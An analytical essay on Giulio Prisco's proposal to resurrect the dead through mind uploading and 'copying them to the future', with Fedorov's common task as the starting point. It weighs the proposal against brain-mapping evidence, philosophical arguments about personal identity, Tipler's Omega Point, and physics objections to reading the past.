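# Giulio Prisco on mind uploading and technological resurrection of the dead

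## What does Prisco claim, and what did he take from Fedorov?

Giulio Prisco (born in Naples in 1957) is an Italian physicist, computer scientist and writer. He argues that science in the far future may bring back everyone who has ever died, through engineering rather than a miracle. This idea is usually called technological resurrection. Prisco proposes reading a person's mind out of the past, as information, and running the copy at a later time, which he calls "copying them to the future". He took the aim from Nikolai Fedorov, a 19th-century Moscow librarian who wanted humanity to raise its dead. The method comes from mind uploading, the proposal that engineers could copy the information that makes up a person's mind into a computer or another medium and run it there.

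Prisco worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and then as a manager at the European Space Agency and the European Union Satellite Centre, before becoming a consultant on information technology and virtual reality. In 2002 he joined the board of the World Transhumanist Association, and later served as its executive director. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people past their biological limits, including death. He also sat on the board of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies until 2021. In 2008 he helped launch the Order of Cosmic Engineers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's profile *Turing Church* (2019), the order called itself an "unreligion", promised to believe nothing on faith, and held its first large meeting inside the online game World of Warcraft. The Turing Church succeeded the order in 2010. It has no building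 or fixed creed, and exists mostly as a website, a newsletter and a series of online discussions.

Prisco makes most of his argument in two books, *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018, second edition 2020) and *Irrational mechanics* (2024). The second title plays on "rational mechanics", Newton's term for the science of forces and motions. Prisco (2023) says in *Book project*, a draft of that book's introduction, that irrational mechanics will extend present science as the irrational numbers extend the rational ones. He describes the book as a "narrative sketch", like the background to a science fiction story, and not as a scientific theory. He writes that "we'll write new and better laws of physics" if the current ones conflict with it.

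### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov (1829–1903) published almost nothing in his lifetime. Friends compiled *The Philosophy of the Common Task* from his manuscripts and published it in 1906. *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection* (Dumsday 2020) summarizes its main argument. Fedorov, a believing Orthodox Christian, held that God intends human beings to carry out a general resurrection with their own technology. He saw death as the evil that touches everyone, and called it a crime. He thought that people who accept death as natural abandon a duty that the living owe to the dead or, as he nearly always put it, that sons owe to their fathers.

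Fedorov also saw raising the dead as a programme for society. He thought people fight because they have no cause big enough to absorb the energy they spend on fighting, and that raising the dead would be such a cause. It would also give scholars the question of why the living die, which he considered better than asking why things exist. Humanity would first learn to control nature, starting with problems such as rainfall and crop failure, and then learn to control mortality.

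Fedorov's method followed from the physics of his day. A body consists of a finite number of particles in a certain arrangement, and decay scatters them. As Prisco explains in *Knocking on Heaven's door*, the chapter on cosmism in *Tales of the Turing Church*, scientists would have to work out the original arrangement and then move the particles back into it. Fedorov hinted at how they might do the first step. In *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology*, Prisco (2015) quotes him on rebuilding bodies using radiation or the outlines that vibrating molecules leave in waves.

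Fedorov's plan required space travel for two reasons. Some particles of the dead would have drifted through the solar system, and perhaps to other worlds, and would have to be collected. The Earth also could not hold everybody who had ever lived, so the resurrected would need other planets. Dumsday notes that Fedorov seems to have expected them to adapt their bodies to those planets rather than alter the planets.

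Fedorov argued that readers who did not believe in a soul had no excuse for doubting resurrection. If the organism is a machine, he wrote, then "reassemble the machine and consciousness will return to it". Dumsday reads this as a debating point, since Fedorov did not think that people are machines. Prisco, however, takes something close to that idea as his working premise. In his April 2012 talk *The Turing Church of Transcendent Engineering*, he describes his worldview as materialist and simply assumes that the brain operates like a computer.

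### What Prisco changed

Prisco calls Fedorov's idea of gathering atoms naive, and generally adds that his own ideas will look just as naive to later scientists. Fedorov needed both the original particles and their arrangement. If a mind is information that another medium can run, only the arrangement is needed. Prisco's shortest definition, in *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 13* (2024), is that mind uploading combined with time travel to the past would permit the resurrection of the dead. Uploading would supply the copy, and time travel, or some other way of getting information from the past, would provide access to the original. When John Clark (2024) raised the question of how exact the copy must be, in a mailing list discussion of *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 14*, he and Prisco agreed that resurrection would not require an exact duplicate of a person's quantum state.

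Prisco also differs from Fedorov on who should do the work. Fedorov wanted a united humanity to start at once, while Prisco leaves it to engineers of the very far future who may not be human in any familiar sense. When Prisco writes "we" in that chapter, he includes artificial intelligences descended from human work, uploaded people, and hybrids of the two. IEET's *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism* (2015), a summary of his 2015 talk in New York, describes post-biological descendants of humanity joining far older civilisations among the stars. In *Tales*, he says that beings able to raise the dead would be practically indistinguishable from God.

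This leaves the people now alive with much less of the common task. Fedorov's plan gave each of them a share in the work, which was supposed to end their wars. Prisco still treats settling space as an urgent job for the present, but he says in *Knocking on Heaven's door* that he prefers to lie back and contemplate the possibilities without fretting over when the technology arrives.

In 2012 a listener asked Prisco why such powerful descendants would bother to resurrect people who died thousands of years ago and left hardly a trace. One answer comes from the physicist Frank Tipler, who expects computing power to grow without limit near the end of the universe, so that resurrection would take almost no effort. Prisco expects it much earlier, when it would still be difficult, so he needs a motive, and the one he gives is love. He would resurrect his parents because he wants to see them again,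 they would want theirs, and so on back through the generations. This is recognisably Fedorov's filial duty, with love in place of duty. A duty to all the dead includes people whom nobody misses, but Prisco's chain reaches them only if each generation wants the one before it back.

### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

The claim reached print in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), by the artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel and Prisco had borrowed the word "cosmism" from the Russian movement that Fedorov inspired, and used it for a transhumanist outlook of their own. According to Goertzel, in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Prisco posted a list of principles to the mailing list of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and Goertzel edited and slightly extended it into the Ten Cosmist Convictions. Most of them concern such things as space travel, virtual worlds and the end of scarcity. Three bear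 on the dead:

- Conviction 2 says that people will develop sentient AI and mind uploading, and that uploading will give an indefinite lifespan to those who choose to leave biology behind.
- Conviction 5 says that they will develop "spacetime engineering" and a scientific "future magic" far beyond present understanding.
- Conviction 6 says that these powers will achieve most of what religions have promised, and that people will eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future".

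The sixth conviction depends on the second and the fifth, and the fifth is the less solid of the two. The second concerns a technology that one can at least describe, with a known starting point in brain scanning. The fifth is that something nobody can yet imagine will turn up, and resurrection depends on that discovery for its access to the past.

All ten convictions use the word "will", so they read like forecasts. The World Religions and Spirituality Project describes them as predictions in form, but with the quality of hopes and goals. In a note that Goertzel prints below the list, Prisco explains that "will" expresses an intention and not an inevitability. The authors want to do these things, are confident that they can, and mean to try as hard as possible. Prisco thus gives up certainty about what will happen but keeps the confidence about what people are able to do, which is the disputed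 part of Conviction 6.

### How firm the claim is

Prisco gives a careful version of his claim in *Knocking on Heaven's door*. He is persuaded that some form of resurrection of the individual person is possible in the physical universe, and he hopes that future scientists will work out how, perhaps in thousands of years or more. He is not certain that they will, and says he doesn't need to be. He expects most, and probably all, of the mechanisms he proposes elsewhere in the book to be wrong.

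The same chapter ends with a long quotation from Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American scientist who considered the question of resurrection in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) and answered no. Turchin wrote that everything known at the time counted against it. But he added that science understands consciousness so poorly that great surprises remain possible, and that nobody can force a person to give up hope. Prisco builds on this qualification. It is a fair reading of Turchin, though our poor understanding of consciousness only leaves resurrection possible and doesn't make it likely.

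Prisco is not always so careful. Elsewhere in the chapter he writes flatly that future science will resurrect everyone who ever lived, and *Irrational mechanics* assures readers that they will live again after death with their loved ones. The note about intentions can cover the first claim, but it hardly fits the second, which promises readers something that other people would have to do. Prisco calls that book a sketch and not a theory, so the cautious version is the one to hold him to.

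Prisco sees no reason to hurry, even if resurrection is several thousand years away, because no time will pass for the dead between death and resurrection. The reasoning is that a dead person experiences nothing, so the wait has no felt length. For the person who wakes, the first moment of the new life seems to follow directly from the last moment of the old one. The bereaved do experience the wait, but only until they die themselves.

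The argument works if the person who wakes is the person who died, and a copy may not be. It also addresses only impatience, not the risk that the civilisation expected to resurrect the dead might perish first, which grows with every additional century. In the draft of chapter 13, Prisco repeats his case from *Futurist spaceflight meditations* (2021) that humanity must settle the solar system as soon as possible, because a catastrophe could destroy a civilisation that lives on one planet.

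### Why immortality is not enough

Prisco thinks that transhumanists, who mostly talk about keeping the living alive, miss half of what people want. In *The Cosmic Visions of the Turing Church*, the October 2010 talk in which he announced the Turing Church, he says religion has a hold on people mainly because they fear death and because they grieve for those they have lost and want to see them again. Life extension addresses only the fear of death. When he offers it to people, he says, they often reply that they see no reason to go on living when their mother and so many others they loved are dead.

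Prisco made the point more personally in a 2012 talk dedicated to his friend Fred Chamberlain, a founder of the cryonics organisation Alcor, who had just died. Alcor had cryopreserved Chamberlain, who had also built a mindfile, a stored record of his life for use in a later reconstruction. Prisco then spoke about his mother, who died in 2001. She left no mindfile, and nobody froze her brain. "Immortality is not enough", he told the audience, because he wants to see her again. Cryonics and mindfiles help only people who prepare in time, and nearly all of the dead did not. His 2019 talk *How to Bring Eduardo Back to Life* uses the example of an ancestor from the 1850s whose year of birth is not even certain.

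Prisco has considered substitutes for an afterlife and found them inadequate. The futurist Ted Chu recommends that people overcome the fear of death by making their interests wider and less personal, until the self matters little. Prisco grants in *Tales* that this satisfies the intellect, but doubts that it can satisfy the emotions of people who care about particular persons. Belief in God without an afterlife would not be enough for him either. Clark quotes a draft of *Irrational mechanics* in which Prisco says that he needs an idea of the afterlife solid enough to suspend disbelief, and that without one he would fall into "paralyzing despair".

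These reasons for wanting resurrection to be possible would be just as strong if it were impossible. Prisco addresses whether it is possible in a May 2025 essay for the Turing Church newsletter, *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited*. After decades of reading about Fedorov, he had begun to read Fedorov's own work in a French translation. He found the book frustrating and hard to relate to, with few interesting passages, and used a postface by the scholar Svetlana Semenova to find them. His position has changed little. He credits Fedorov with the idea, sets aside the 19th-century methods, and leaves the real ones to the science of the very far future. He notes that Fedorov did much the same, admitting that the project might look impossible to the science of his own day.

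The essay then discusses David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Prisco agrees, but adds that "we can derive an is from an ought". He says technology constantly turns what ought to be into what is, and resurrection would complete that work. Prisco uses "derive" to mean building something, whereas Hume's argument was about inference. An "ought" can give engineers a reason to try, and sometimes they succeed, as they did with flight, but having reasons to want perpetual motion did not make it possible. Whether technological resurrection is possible depends on what a copy of a mind would be, and on whether enough information about the past survives to make one.

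## What does mind uploading contribute, and would the copy be the same person?

Prisco's proposal assumes that a person is a pattern of information. In his 2010 talk he said, "Our brains are machines, our minds are programs." He admitted that the analogy is oversimplified but thought it basically sound. The Turing Church takes its name from the Church–Turing thesis, a principle in the theory of computation. Prisco paraphrases it as the claim that what one computer can do, another can also do. If the brain is a computer, another machine could run the same mind.

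The thesis is about which calculations a mechanical procedure can carry out, and it does not establish that the brain is a computer. Prisco's argument therefore also requires that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters to the mind, that the computer would then have experiences, and that the resulting mind would be the person who died and not a new person with the same memories. He argues that uploading breaks no law of nature, so only an engineering problem remains. This supports the claim about reproducing a brain but does little for the claims about experience and identity, because even if engineers built a perfect working duplicate, philosophers could still disagree about who it was.

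### Where the pattern could come from

Uploading usually means scanning a brain, either living or preserved after death. Soft uploading instead uses a mindfile, a collection of the person's letters, photographs, recordings and answers to questions. Prisco adds the idea of reading a person directly from the past, for instance with the scanning device he imagined in his 2019 talk.

Most of the dead left neither a preserved brain nor a mindfile, so the promise to bring back everyone depends on reading information from the past. But even engineers who could look into a brain in the year 1200 would need to know which of its features to copy and how to make the copy run. Neuroscientists are now working on both problems with the brains available to them.

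### How far brain mapping has got

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. The largest complete one covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, and counted 166,691 neurons in their 2025 preprint. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) report 125 million connections and write that mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is not yet possible. The largest human sample is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

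Researchers have also begun to simulate nervous systems from these maps. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a female fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons and connected it to a simulated body. Without any training, the simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping the number of connections the same, it reached 18%.

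Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, disputes this apparently strong evidence that wiring alone carries behaviour. He rebuilt the navigating fly and found that its success came from a hand-written steering rule, to which the network contributed a single number. He also ran the male and female connectomes in simulated bodies. The wiring produced reflexes and rhythms, and extended the fly's proboscis towards sugar, but he had to add engineered controllers for coordinated six-legged walking and stable flight.

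In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) writes that "we have not uploaded flies", contrary to popular accounts of this work. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers fill these in with standard values. That can work tolerably well for flies, because their brains are wired much alike, but in mammals much of what the cortex does comes from learning. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to resurrect a particular person, because what distinguishes one person from another is largely what each has learned.

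The same caution applies to the biggest simulations. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulated mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex in that detail, so the model cannot be a copy of any one mouse's cortex. Anton Arkhipov, who helped lead the project, told GeekWire that running such a model does not make it complete or accurate.

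For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists whether a preserved brain could hold a person's memories. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. They gave a median probability of 41% that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, though their answers clustered around 75% and around 10%. Only 5% thought that reading a memory would require information about quantum-level properties, which fits Prisco's view that a copy need not match the original's quantum state. Fewer than one in eight of the people invited replied, so the respondents may be unusually interested in brain preservation.

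The evidence is still opinion, because nobody has read a memory out of a static map of a brain. The foundation Carboncopies describes a planned grand prize of $100,000 for the first true demonstration. In 2010 Prisco expected uploading within this century, but the median respondent in the survey expected a human emulation around 2125. The delay matters a great deal to people who hope to be scanned themselves, though hardly at all to a plan that allows thousands of years.

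### The dispute over mindfiles

William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist, and Martine Rothblatt, who leads the Terasem movement, think a sufficiently rich mindfile could be enough. Bainbridge has worked mainly on questionnaires. In the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2023), he describes a phone app that asked 5,081 Americans how good it is to have each of 100 personality traits and how far they had it themselves. He considers the standard five personality dimensions only a starting point, and says our ability to document personality must advance greatly. But he writes that "we do not need to die" if a lasting culture preserves vast information about its members' memories and translates it into artificial intelligence.

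Rothblatt has proposed a test, quoted by Bainbridge, in which psychologists would review a person's recorded interactions and interview software built from those recordings. The experiment, planned to run for decades, would compare the two assessments. It could show that the software resembles the person closely enough to satisfy an expert, but not whether there is anyone there to be resurrected.

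Prisco told his 2019 audience that he had often discussed the matter with both of them and disagreed. His example was the autobiography of Eduardo Scarpetta, a Neapolitan actor and playwright who died in 1925 and whom Prisco considers his ancestor. The book is a kind of mindfile, but no book can record a whole life. It also makes Scarpetta seem like a very nice man, and Prisco became less sure of this after reading what other people had written.

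The flattery is easier to fix than the incompleteness, because other people's accounts can correct it, as they did for Prisco. Bainbridge, who knows that respondents tend to give socially acceptable answers, would like to add measures of how people actually behave. But more records would not necessarily fix the incompleteness. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. They call it a simulation because it reproduces what the person wrote but not the brain processes behind the writing. An emulation would reproduce those processes too. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the diary model will probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

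They argue that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same diary. A bigger mindfile narrows the range, but it is hard to see how it could recover a memory that left no mark on anything the person wrote, said or did. Bainbridge and Rothblatt could reply that such memories matter little to a person's identity. That may be true of some, but people also have private thoughts and regrets that matter a great deal to them, and they may deliberately leave these out of the record.

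Prisco was more positive about mindfiles in his earlier talks. In 2010 he said that soft uploading might become viable in a few decades. He also told his audience that he had given Google permission to open his Gmail account in fifty years and use it to "upload me to the future", which he called a half joke. He thought the account might hold hundreds of terabytes by then, and that this data, together with other information, could yield a sufficiently accurate copy of him.

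By 2012 Prisco was saying that a mindfile "perhaps is not enough". He compared Fred Chamberlain's mindfile to a black-and-white picture that data from Chamberlain's frozen brain would have to colour in. Prisco still expected artificial intelligence to fill many of the gaps from public sources. He had few visual memories of a house where he lived at about the age of five, for example, but Google Street View could show the street. If he lost his Italian, a future system could restore it from the mass of Italian online.

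Prisco's view changed from "perhaps viable" in 2010 to "perhaps not enough" in 2012 and a plain no in 2019. Part of the difference may come from the examples, since a single book by a man born in the 1850s is a much poorer mindfile than a lifetime of email. However, he never treated the mindfile as the only source, and in 2019 he still accepted that surviving records can help complete a mindfile.

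The Street View example also has a problem that Prisco did not mention. He barely remembered the house, so a system that gave his copy a clear memory of it would have improved on him instead of recovering him.

### Would a perfect copy be the person who died?

Suppose the pattern is complete and the copy runs. In 2012 Prisco said that an emulation of Chamberlain should be good enough for everyone to accept, above all Chamberlain himself and his wife Linda. Linda's acceptance would be some evidence that the copy was Chamberlain, but the copy's own acceptance would add very little, because anyone with all of Chamberlain's memories would believe he was Chamberlain, whether or not he was.

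The philosopher Eric Olson (2015), in *Life After Death and the Devastation of the Grave*, argues that the copy would not be the same person. He uses the transporter from *Star Trek*, which scans the captain on a planet, scatters his atoms, and builds a man exactly like him on board the ship. Viewers accept that the captain has travelled. But suppose the machine scans him harmlessly, as an X-ray would, and still builds the man on the ship. There are now two men, and they cannot both be the captain, because then they would be the same man. The man on the planet never left, so he must be the captain and the man on the ship a replica. The machine made the man on the ship in the same way in both stories, so if he is a replica in one, it is hard to see why he should be the captain in the other.

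Copying someone to the future is like the harmless scan. If engineers read Scarpetta's mind as it was in 1900, he would go on living in Naples for another 25 years and then die. They could avoid the awkward overlap by reading his mind as it was at the moment of his death, but the copying method would be the same.

Prisco illustrated his idea in 2010 with a short film made in the Game of Life, a simulated world in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. In the film, someone copies a pattern that is about to be destroyed in a hostile environment and restores it in a friendlier one. The film is persuasive because a pattern in the Game of Life is only an arrangement of cells, so an identical arrangement seems to be all anyone could want. Olson and Prisco disagree about whether people are also only arrangements.

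R. Michael Perry, a computer scientist and advocate of cryonics, defends the view that the copy would be the same person in his book *Forever for All* (2000). In his view, survival requires psychological connectedness, which means that the later person must remember the earlier life and carry on its character and aims. It does not require continuity, an unbroken process linking the two. Some medical evidence supports this. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that patients keep their long-term memories through operations in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation, leaving the brain inactive, so a mind can stop and start again. But these patients wake with the same brain, so their cases do not show that a mind can stop in one body and start in another.

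Connectedness also differs from identity because one person can be connected to several successors. A defender of Perry's view can accept this and say that each successor carries on the life, and that nobody should ask for more. I may want more if I am dying, and it is not clear what argument could show that I am wrong to want it.

Olson has another argument, which does not depend on duplicates. A dead body eventually decays until nothing of its structure remains, which he calls total destruction. He compares this to the Colossus of Rhodes, an ancient statue that fell in an earthquake and was later melted down. A hotel in Las Vegas could build a perfect replica, but it would be a modern statue, even if it were made from the original atoms. The argument therefore counts against Fedorov's method as well as Prisco's. Olson adds that a person has no fixed set of original atoms to collect, since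 the body replaces nearly all of them and many have belonged to other people.

He explains these cases by the principle that a thing continues to exist only if its later state is in some way a direct result of its earlier state. Food and medicine can help a person go on existing, but they cannot be the whole cause. When engineers build a copy from a record, the copy's state results directly from what they do, not from the person's earlier state.

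The answer depends largely on whether the link between Scarpetta and his copy is direct. The copy would owe its memories to Scarpetta, and if he had lived differently, the engineers would have built a different man. Olson considers this link too roundabout because it runs through scanners and storage, and because the machine could have built the same man even if there had never been an original. That would have required an extraordinary coincidence, however. Olson concedes that he can't fully explain why copying a thing's structure fails to bring it back.

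Olson's examples are all physical objects, and they work less well for things like novels. If someone burned every copy of a novel and a reader who knew it by heart wrote it out again, it would be the same novel. Prisco's argument works only if people are more like novels than statues. The way we ordinarily talk about people supports Olson, since we would not say a man had left the room because an exact copy of him had appeared next door.

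Preserving the brain helps a little, because Olson allows room for debate when large parts of a body survive and are repaired. Chamberlain might therefore return if doctors could revive his own brain. Scanning that brain and running the result on a computer would instead make a copy of him, as the transporter does.

### Prisco's answers to his audience

Two questions after the 2019 talk touched on these problems. One listener asked what would happen if Eduardo Scarpetta were already doing something better and did not want to come back. Prisco replied that Scarpetta loved life, and asked who had said there must be only one of him. He said that Scarpetta had been many characters as an actor, so "what's wrong with one more?" Prisco added that two Scarpettas could do different things at once, and he thought one of them would want to return.

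This answer is the right one for someone who thinks that people are patterns. It removes the worry that duplicates would make resurrection impossible, because it no longer requires the revived person to be the one and only original. The comparison with acting is weaker, because one man played all of Scarpetta's roles and remembered each of them, whereas two revived Eduardos would have separate experiences and neither would remember the other's. The answer also casts doubt on Prisco's assurance that the dead close their eyes and simply wake up later. If two people wake, the dying man cannot be identical with both, and Prisco does not say what the dying man should expect.

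Another listener asked why anyone outside ordinary time would bother to copy Eduardo, since for them he is always there. The question assumes a block universe, in which past, present and future all exist equally. Prisco answered that the permanent Eduardo is not necessarily able to have experiences and is "more like a page on a book". To make him think and feel again, somebody would have to copy him.

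That gives a reason to make the copy, but it is hard to reconcile with the block universe. Scarpetta thought and felt in 1900, and if 1900 still exists, so do those thoughts and feelings. The revived Eduardo would also be in the block, on a later page. If being on a page rules out experience, neither he nor anyone in the audience would have any. Prisco could instead say that Scarpetta's experiences exist but end in 1925, and that a copy would add new ones. This is a better reason to revive him, but it leaves open whether the new experiences would be Scarpetta's.

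## How could the minds of the dead be recovered from the past?

To bring back Eduardo Scarpetta, engineers would need a description of his brain as it was in 1925 or earlier, but that brain has decayed. Prisco has collected many proposals for getting such a description, ranging from a computer that runs every possible human being to a record of the past that already exists in nature. He told his 2019 audience that nobody yet knows enough science to say which is right.

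### Emulation at the end of time

The most detailed proposal comes from Frank Tipler. Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, assumes that life can continue for ever and works out what the universe would then have to be like. He defines life as information processing, and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test, which requires it to behave convincingly like a human being. Life continues for ever if it processes an infinite amount of information before time ends. The argument runs as follows:

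1. The universe must stop expanding and collapse. If it expanded for ever, the parts of a living system would drift so far apart that signals between them would need unlimited energy.
2. The collapse provides power. Storing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which rises with temperature, so the total that life can store depends on the integral of P/T over time, where P is the available power and T the temperature. T grows without limit in the collapse. But a universe that shrinks at different rates in different directions also becomes hotter in some directions than in others, and machines can run on the difference. Tipler calculates that this makes the total infinite.
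3. Life must spread through the whole universe, and every region must stay in contact with every other. All histories then end in a single point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point.
4. Thinking speeds up without limit as the end approaches. The collapse takes a finite time by the clock but has room for infinitely many thoughts, so its inhabitants never experience an end.

These inhabitants might recover the dead from the light that once left each person. In such a universe, that light eventually converges on the Omega Point, and they could intercept it on the way. Tipler admits that he has ignored the matter that blocks light and the scrambling of light as it travels, so he cannot say how much information would survive.

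His fallback needs no information about individuals. He estimates that a human brain can store about 10¹⁵ bits, which allows 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ different sets of memories. Human DNA allows about 10 to the power of a million different people. The number of combinations is about 300 trillion digits long but finite, so a computer of unlimited power could run every possible person with every possible memory, including everyone who ever lived.

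Astronomers reported in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which counts against Tipler's theory because it needs the universe to collapse. Tipler told the science writer John Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that he had expected an acceleration only during the collapse, and called this the worst mistake of his life. He still thinks the collapse must come. Black holes slowly evaporate, and he argues that one that evaporated completely would destroy information, which quantum theory forbids, so the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating. But Stephen Hawking, who first argued that evaporation destroys information, changed his mind in 2004, and most physicists who work on the problem now expect the information to escape with the radiation. If they are right, black holes can evaporate completely without destroying information, and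 Tipler's argument for a collapse fails.

In *Colonising the Galaxies*, written in early 1999, the philosopher Graham Oppy already thought that the astronomical evidence was against Tipler. He also doubted that anything could live in heat that tears protons and neutrons apart. Even if something could, the complete record of the past would be available only at the Omega Point. That point is a mathematical limit, not a moment in time, so there may never be a time when anyone can use the whole record.

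Oppy also questions the fallback. Tipler's count of possible people is finite only if a state of mind can be specified without mentioning the person's surroundings and history. Many philosophers deny that it can. On their view, Scarpetta's thoughts about Naples were about Naples partly because he had lived there. To be sure of including him, the computer might have to run every possible universe, including those that contain computers running every possible universe. Oppy doubts that this is logically possible.

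A simpler problem is that the computer would run the real Scarpetta and also one who remembers different parents, with nothing in the calculation to show which of them had lived. Tipler answers that every possible person does live in some branch of the quantum multiverse, so the resurrected would probably not care which history they belonged to. That may satisfy the resurrected person, but it is less useful to Prisco, who wants to see his own mother and would have no way to pick her out. There would not even be the indirect link through a scanner, which Olson rejected.

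Oppy's last objection is that an emulation only represents a person and that nothing in the computer is conscious. He treats this as obvious, but he does not raise the same objection to a robot that duplicates a person's functions. If a robot with a computer for a brain could think, it is hard to see why the computer would stop thinking when connected to a simulated body.

### Soft Tiplerianism

In a 2007 essay for IEET, Prisco defined "Soft Tiplerianism" as the view that future technology may be able to resurrect the dead by some kind of copying to the future. This view keeps Tipler's hope of resurrection without committing to his mechanism. Prisco thought Tipler's later book, *The Physics of Immortality*, stretched some analogies much too far. He also doubted that anyone can say much about the abilities and motives of beings millions of years more advanced than us.

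Prisco answered the astronomical objection by saying that intelligent life might change the fate of the universe. Tipler had suggested that life could cancel the acceleration of the universe's expansion by spreading everywhere. Prisco liked the attitude of fixing what one doesn't like, but admitted that he had not "the faintest idea" whether engineering on that scale is possible. He claimed only that resurrection is feasible in principle, because it does not contradict the known laws of physics.

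Dropping the mechanism protects Prisco from most of Oppy's objections. However, without a mechanism, nobody can check the proposal against the laws of physics, so it means little to say that it contradicts none of them. Prisco also suggested that better methods might turn up long before the end of the universe, and those methods are specific enough to check.

### Looking into the past

Prisco's example in 2007, and again in 2015, was *The Light of Other Days* (2000), a novel that Stephen Baxter wrote from a synopsis by Arthur C. Clarke. As he retells it, scientists discover that space-time is full of microscopic wormholes, tunnels between distant places and times. They learn to send data through the wormholes and use them to watch the past. Then they add brain-sensing technology, copy the minds of the dead and upload them to the present.

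General relativity permits wormholes in theory, but a wormhole collapses before a signal can cross it unless something with negative energy holds it open. Quantum physics allows small amounts of negative energy in special conditions, but nobody knows how to collect enough.

A wormhole to the past is harder still. The usual method is to leave one mouth at home and take the other on a very fast round trip. Moving clocks run slow, so the travelling mouth might age one year while the one at home ages ten. Anyone who entered the travelled mouth would then come out of the other one nine years earlier. But the tunnel cannot lead back to a time before the wormhole existed, so engineers who built one in the year 3000 could not use it to see Naples in 1925.

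The wormholes in the novel avoid this limit because they are natural and have always been there. In the draft chapter on cosmic engineers, Prisco reports that the physicist Kip Thorne is sceptical of natural wormholes that anything could pass through, and thinks the only real hope is that an ultra-advanced civilisation might make them. Prisco replies that technology is a natural process, so nature can do whatever a civilisation can do. He could add that an older civilisation may have built wormholes before 1925, though one of them would still need an end close to Scarpetta's head.

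Looking into the past could also cause paradoxes if it changed what happened. Prisco suggests that past and future may adjust to each other so that no contradiction arises, or that a change may start a parallel timeline. Physicists have studied both ideas, but neither provides a way to get a signal out of the past.

In the 2019 talk, Prisco turned to extra dimensions instead. In some versions of string theory, the world people perceive is a membrane, or "brane", inside a larger space called the bulk. Familiar matter and light cannot leave the brane, but gravity can, and perhaps some undiscovered particles can too. Prisco imagined that beings in the bulk could bring a scanner right up to the brane and take a very detailed picture of Scarpetta. They could then restore him on another brane and let him wake in a simulation of the house he built in Naples, so he would feel at home.

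An extra dimension would explain how the scanner sees inside a skull without opening it, just as someone looking down at a drawing on a sheet of paper can see inside a closed circle. But that person can't see the paper as it was yesterday. To reach the past, Prisco needs a further idea, and he briefly suggests that a complicated path through the bulk might lead to what people on the brane would call an earlier time. He told the audience that this was theory and not established science. Physicists have looked for extra dimensions by testing gravity down to about a twentieth of a millimetre and by studying particle collisions, and have found no sign of them.

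Quantum entanglement cannot by itself carry information from the past, though it looks more promising because it certainly exists. Two particles can share a state such as (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2, in which neither has a definite spin but measurements along the same direction always give opposite results. Suppose that one such particle was in Naples in 1925 and an engineer has the other today. The engineer is equally likely to find "up" or "down", whatever anyone did to the Naples particle, including whether they measured it and in which direction. With many such pairs, someone could see the pattern of opposites only by comparing the two lists of results, and the Naples list would have to reach the present by ordinary means.

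Prisco (2024), in *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 10*, accepts that entanglement seems unable to carry signals faster than light, but suggests that people may not have found the way yet. This understates the difficulty, because this limit follows from the mathematics of quantum theory for every entangled state and every measurement. Better equipment could not overcome it unless quantum theory itself were wrong somewhere. Prisco is open to that and hopes for a deeper theory that would make sense of entanglement, but he currently has no evidence for one that allows such signals.

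### Reconstruction from traces

In 2015, Prisco used "quantum archaeology" to mean reading the past through undiscovered quantum effects. Other people use the term for a more conventional idea. *Quantum Archaeology*, a page from the Mormon Transhumanist Association, of which Prisco is a member, defines it as working out earlier states of the world from the physical traces they left, by running the equations backwards.

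The idea starts from a sound principle of quantum theory, that information is conserved in a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. Two different starting states never turn into the same final state. If U is the operation that takes the state ψ forward in time, its inverse recovers the past state, ψ(past) = U⁻¹ψ(present). When someone burns a letter, the exact state of the smoke, ash, heat and light still determines what the letter said.

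To use the equation, however, engineers would need to know the exact state of everything the letter or the brain has affected since. Some of it would be out of reach. They could not measure the rest exactly either, because under quantum theory no one can determine an unknown state exactly from a single copy, and there is only one copy of the smoke.

The light that left Scarpetta in 1925 is now about 101 light-years away. Nothing travels faster than light, so a probe launched today would never catch up. Engineers therefore do not have the closed system that the equation requires, because they cannot recover the escaping light. Tipler could hope to get it back only because in his model the universe collapses. He notes that in a spatially infinite universe such information would scatter and never come together again.

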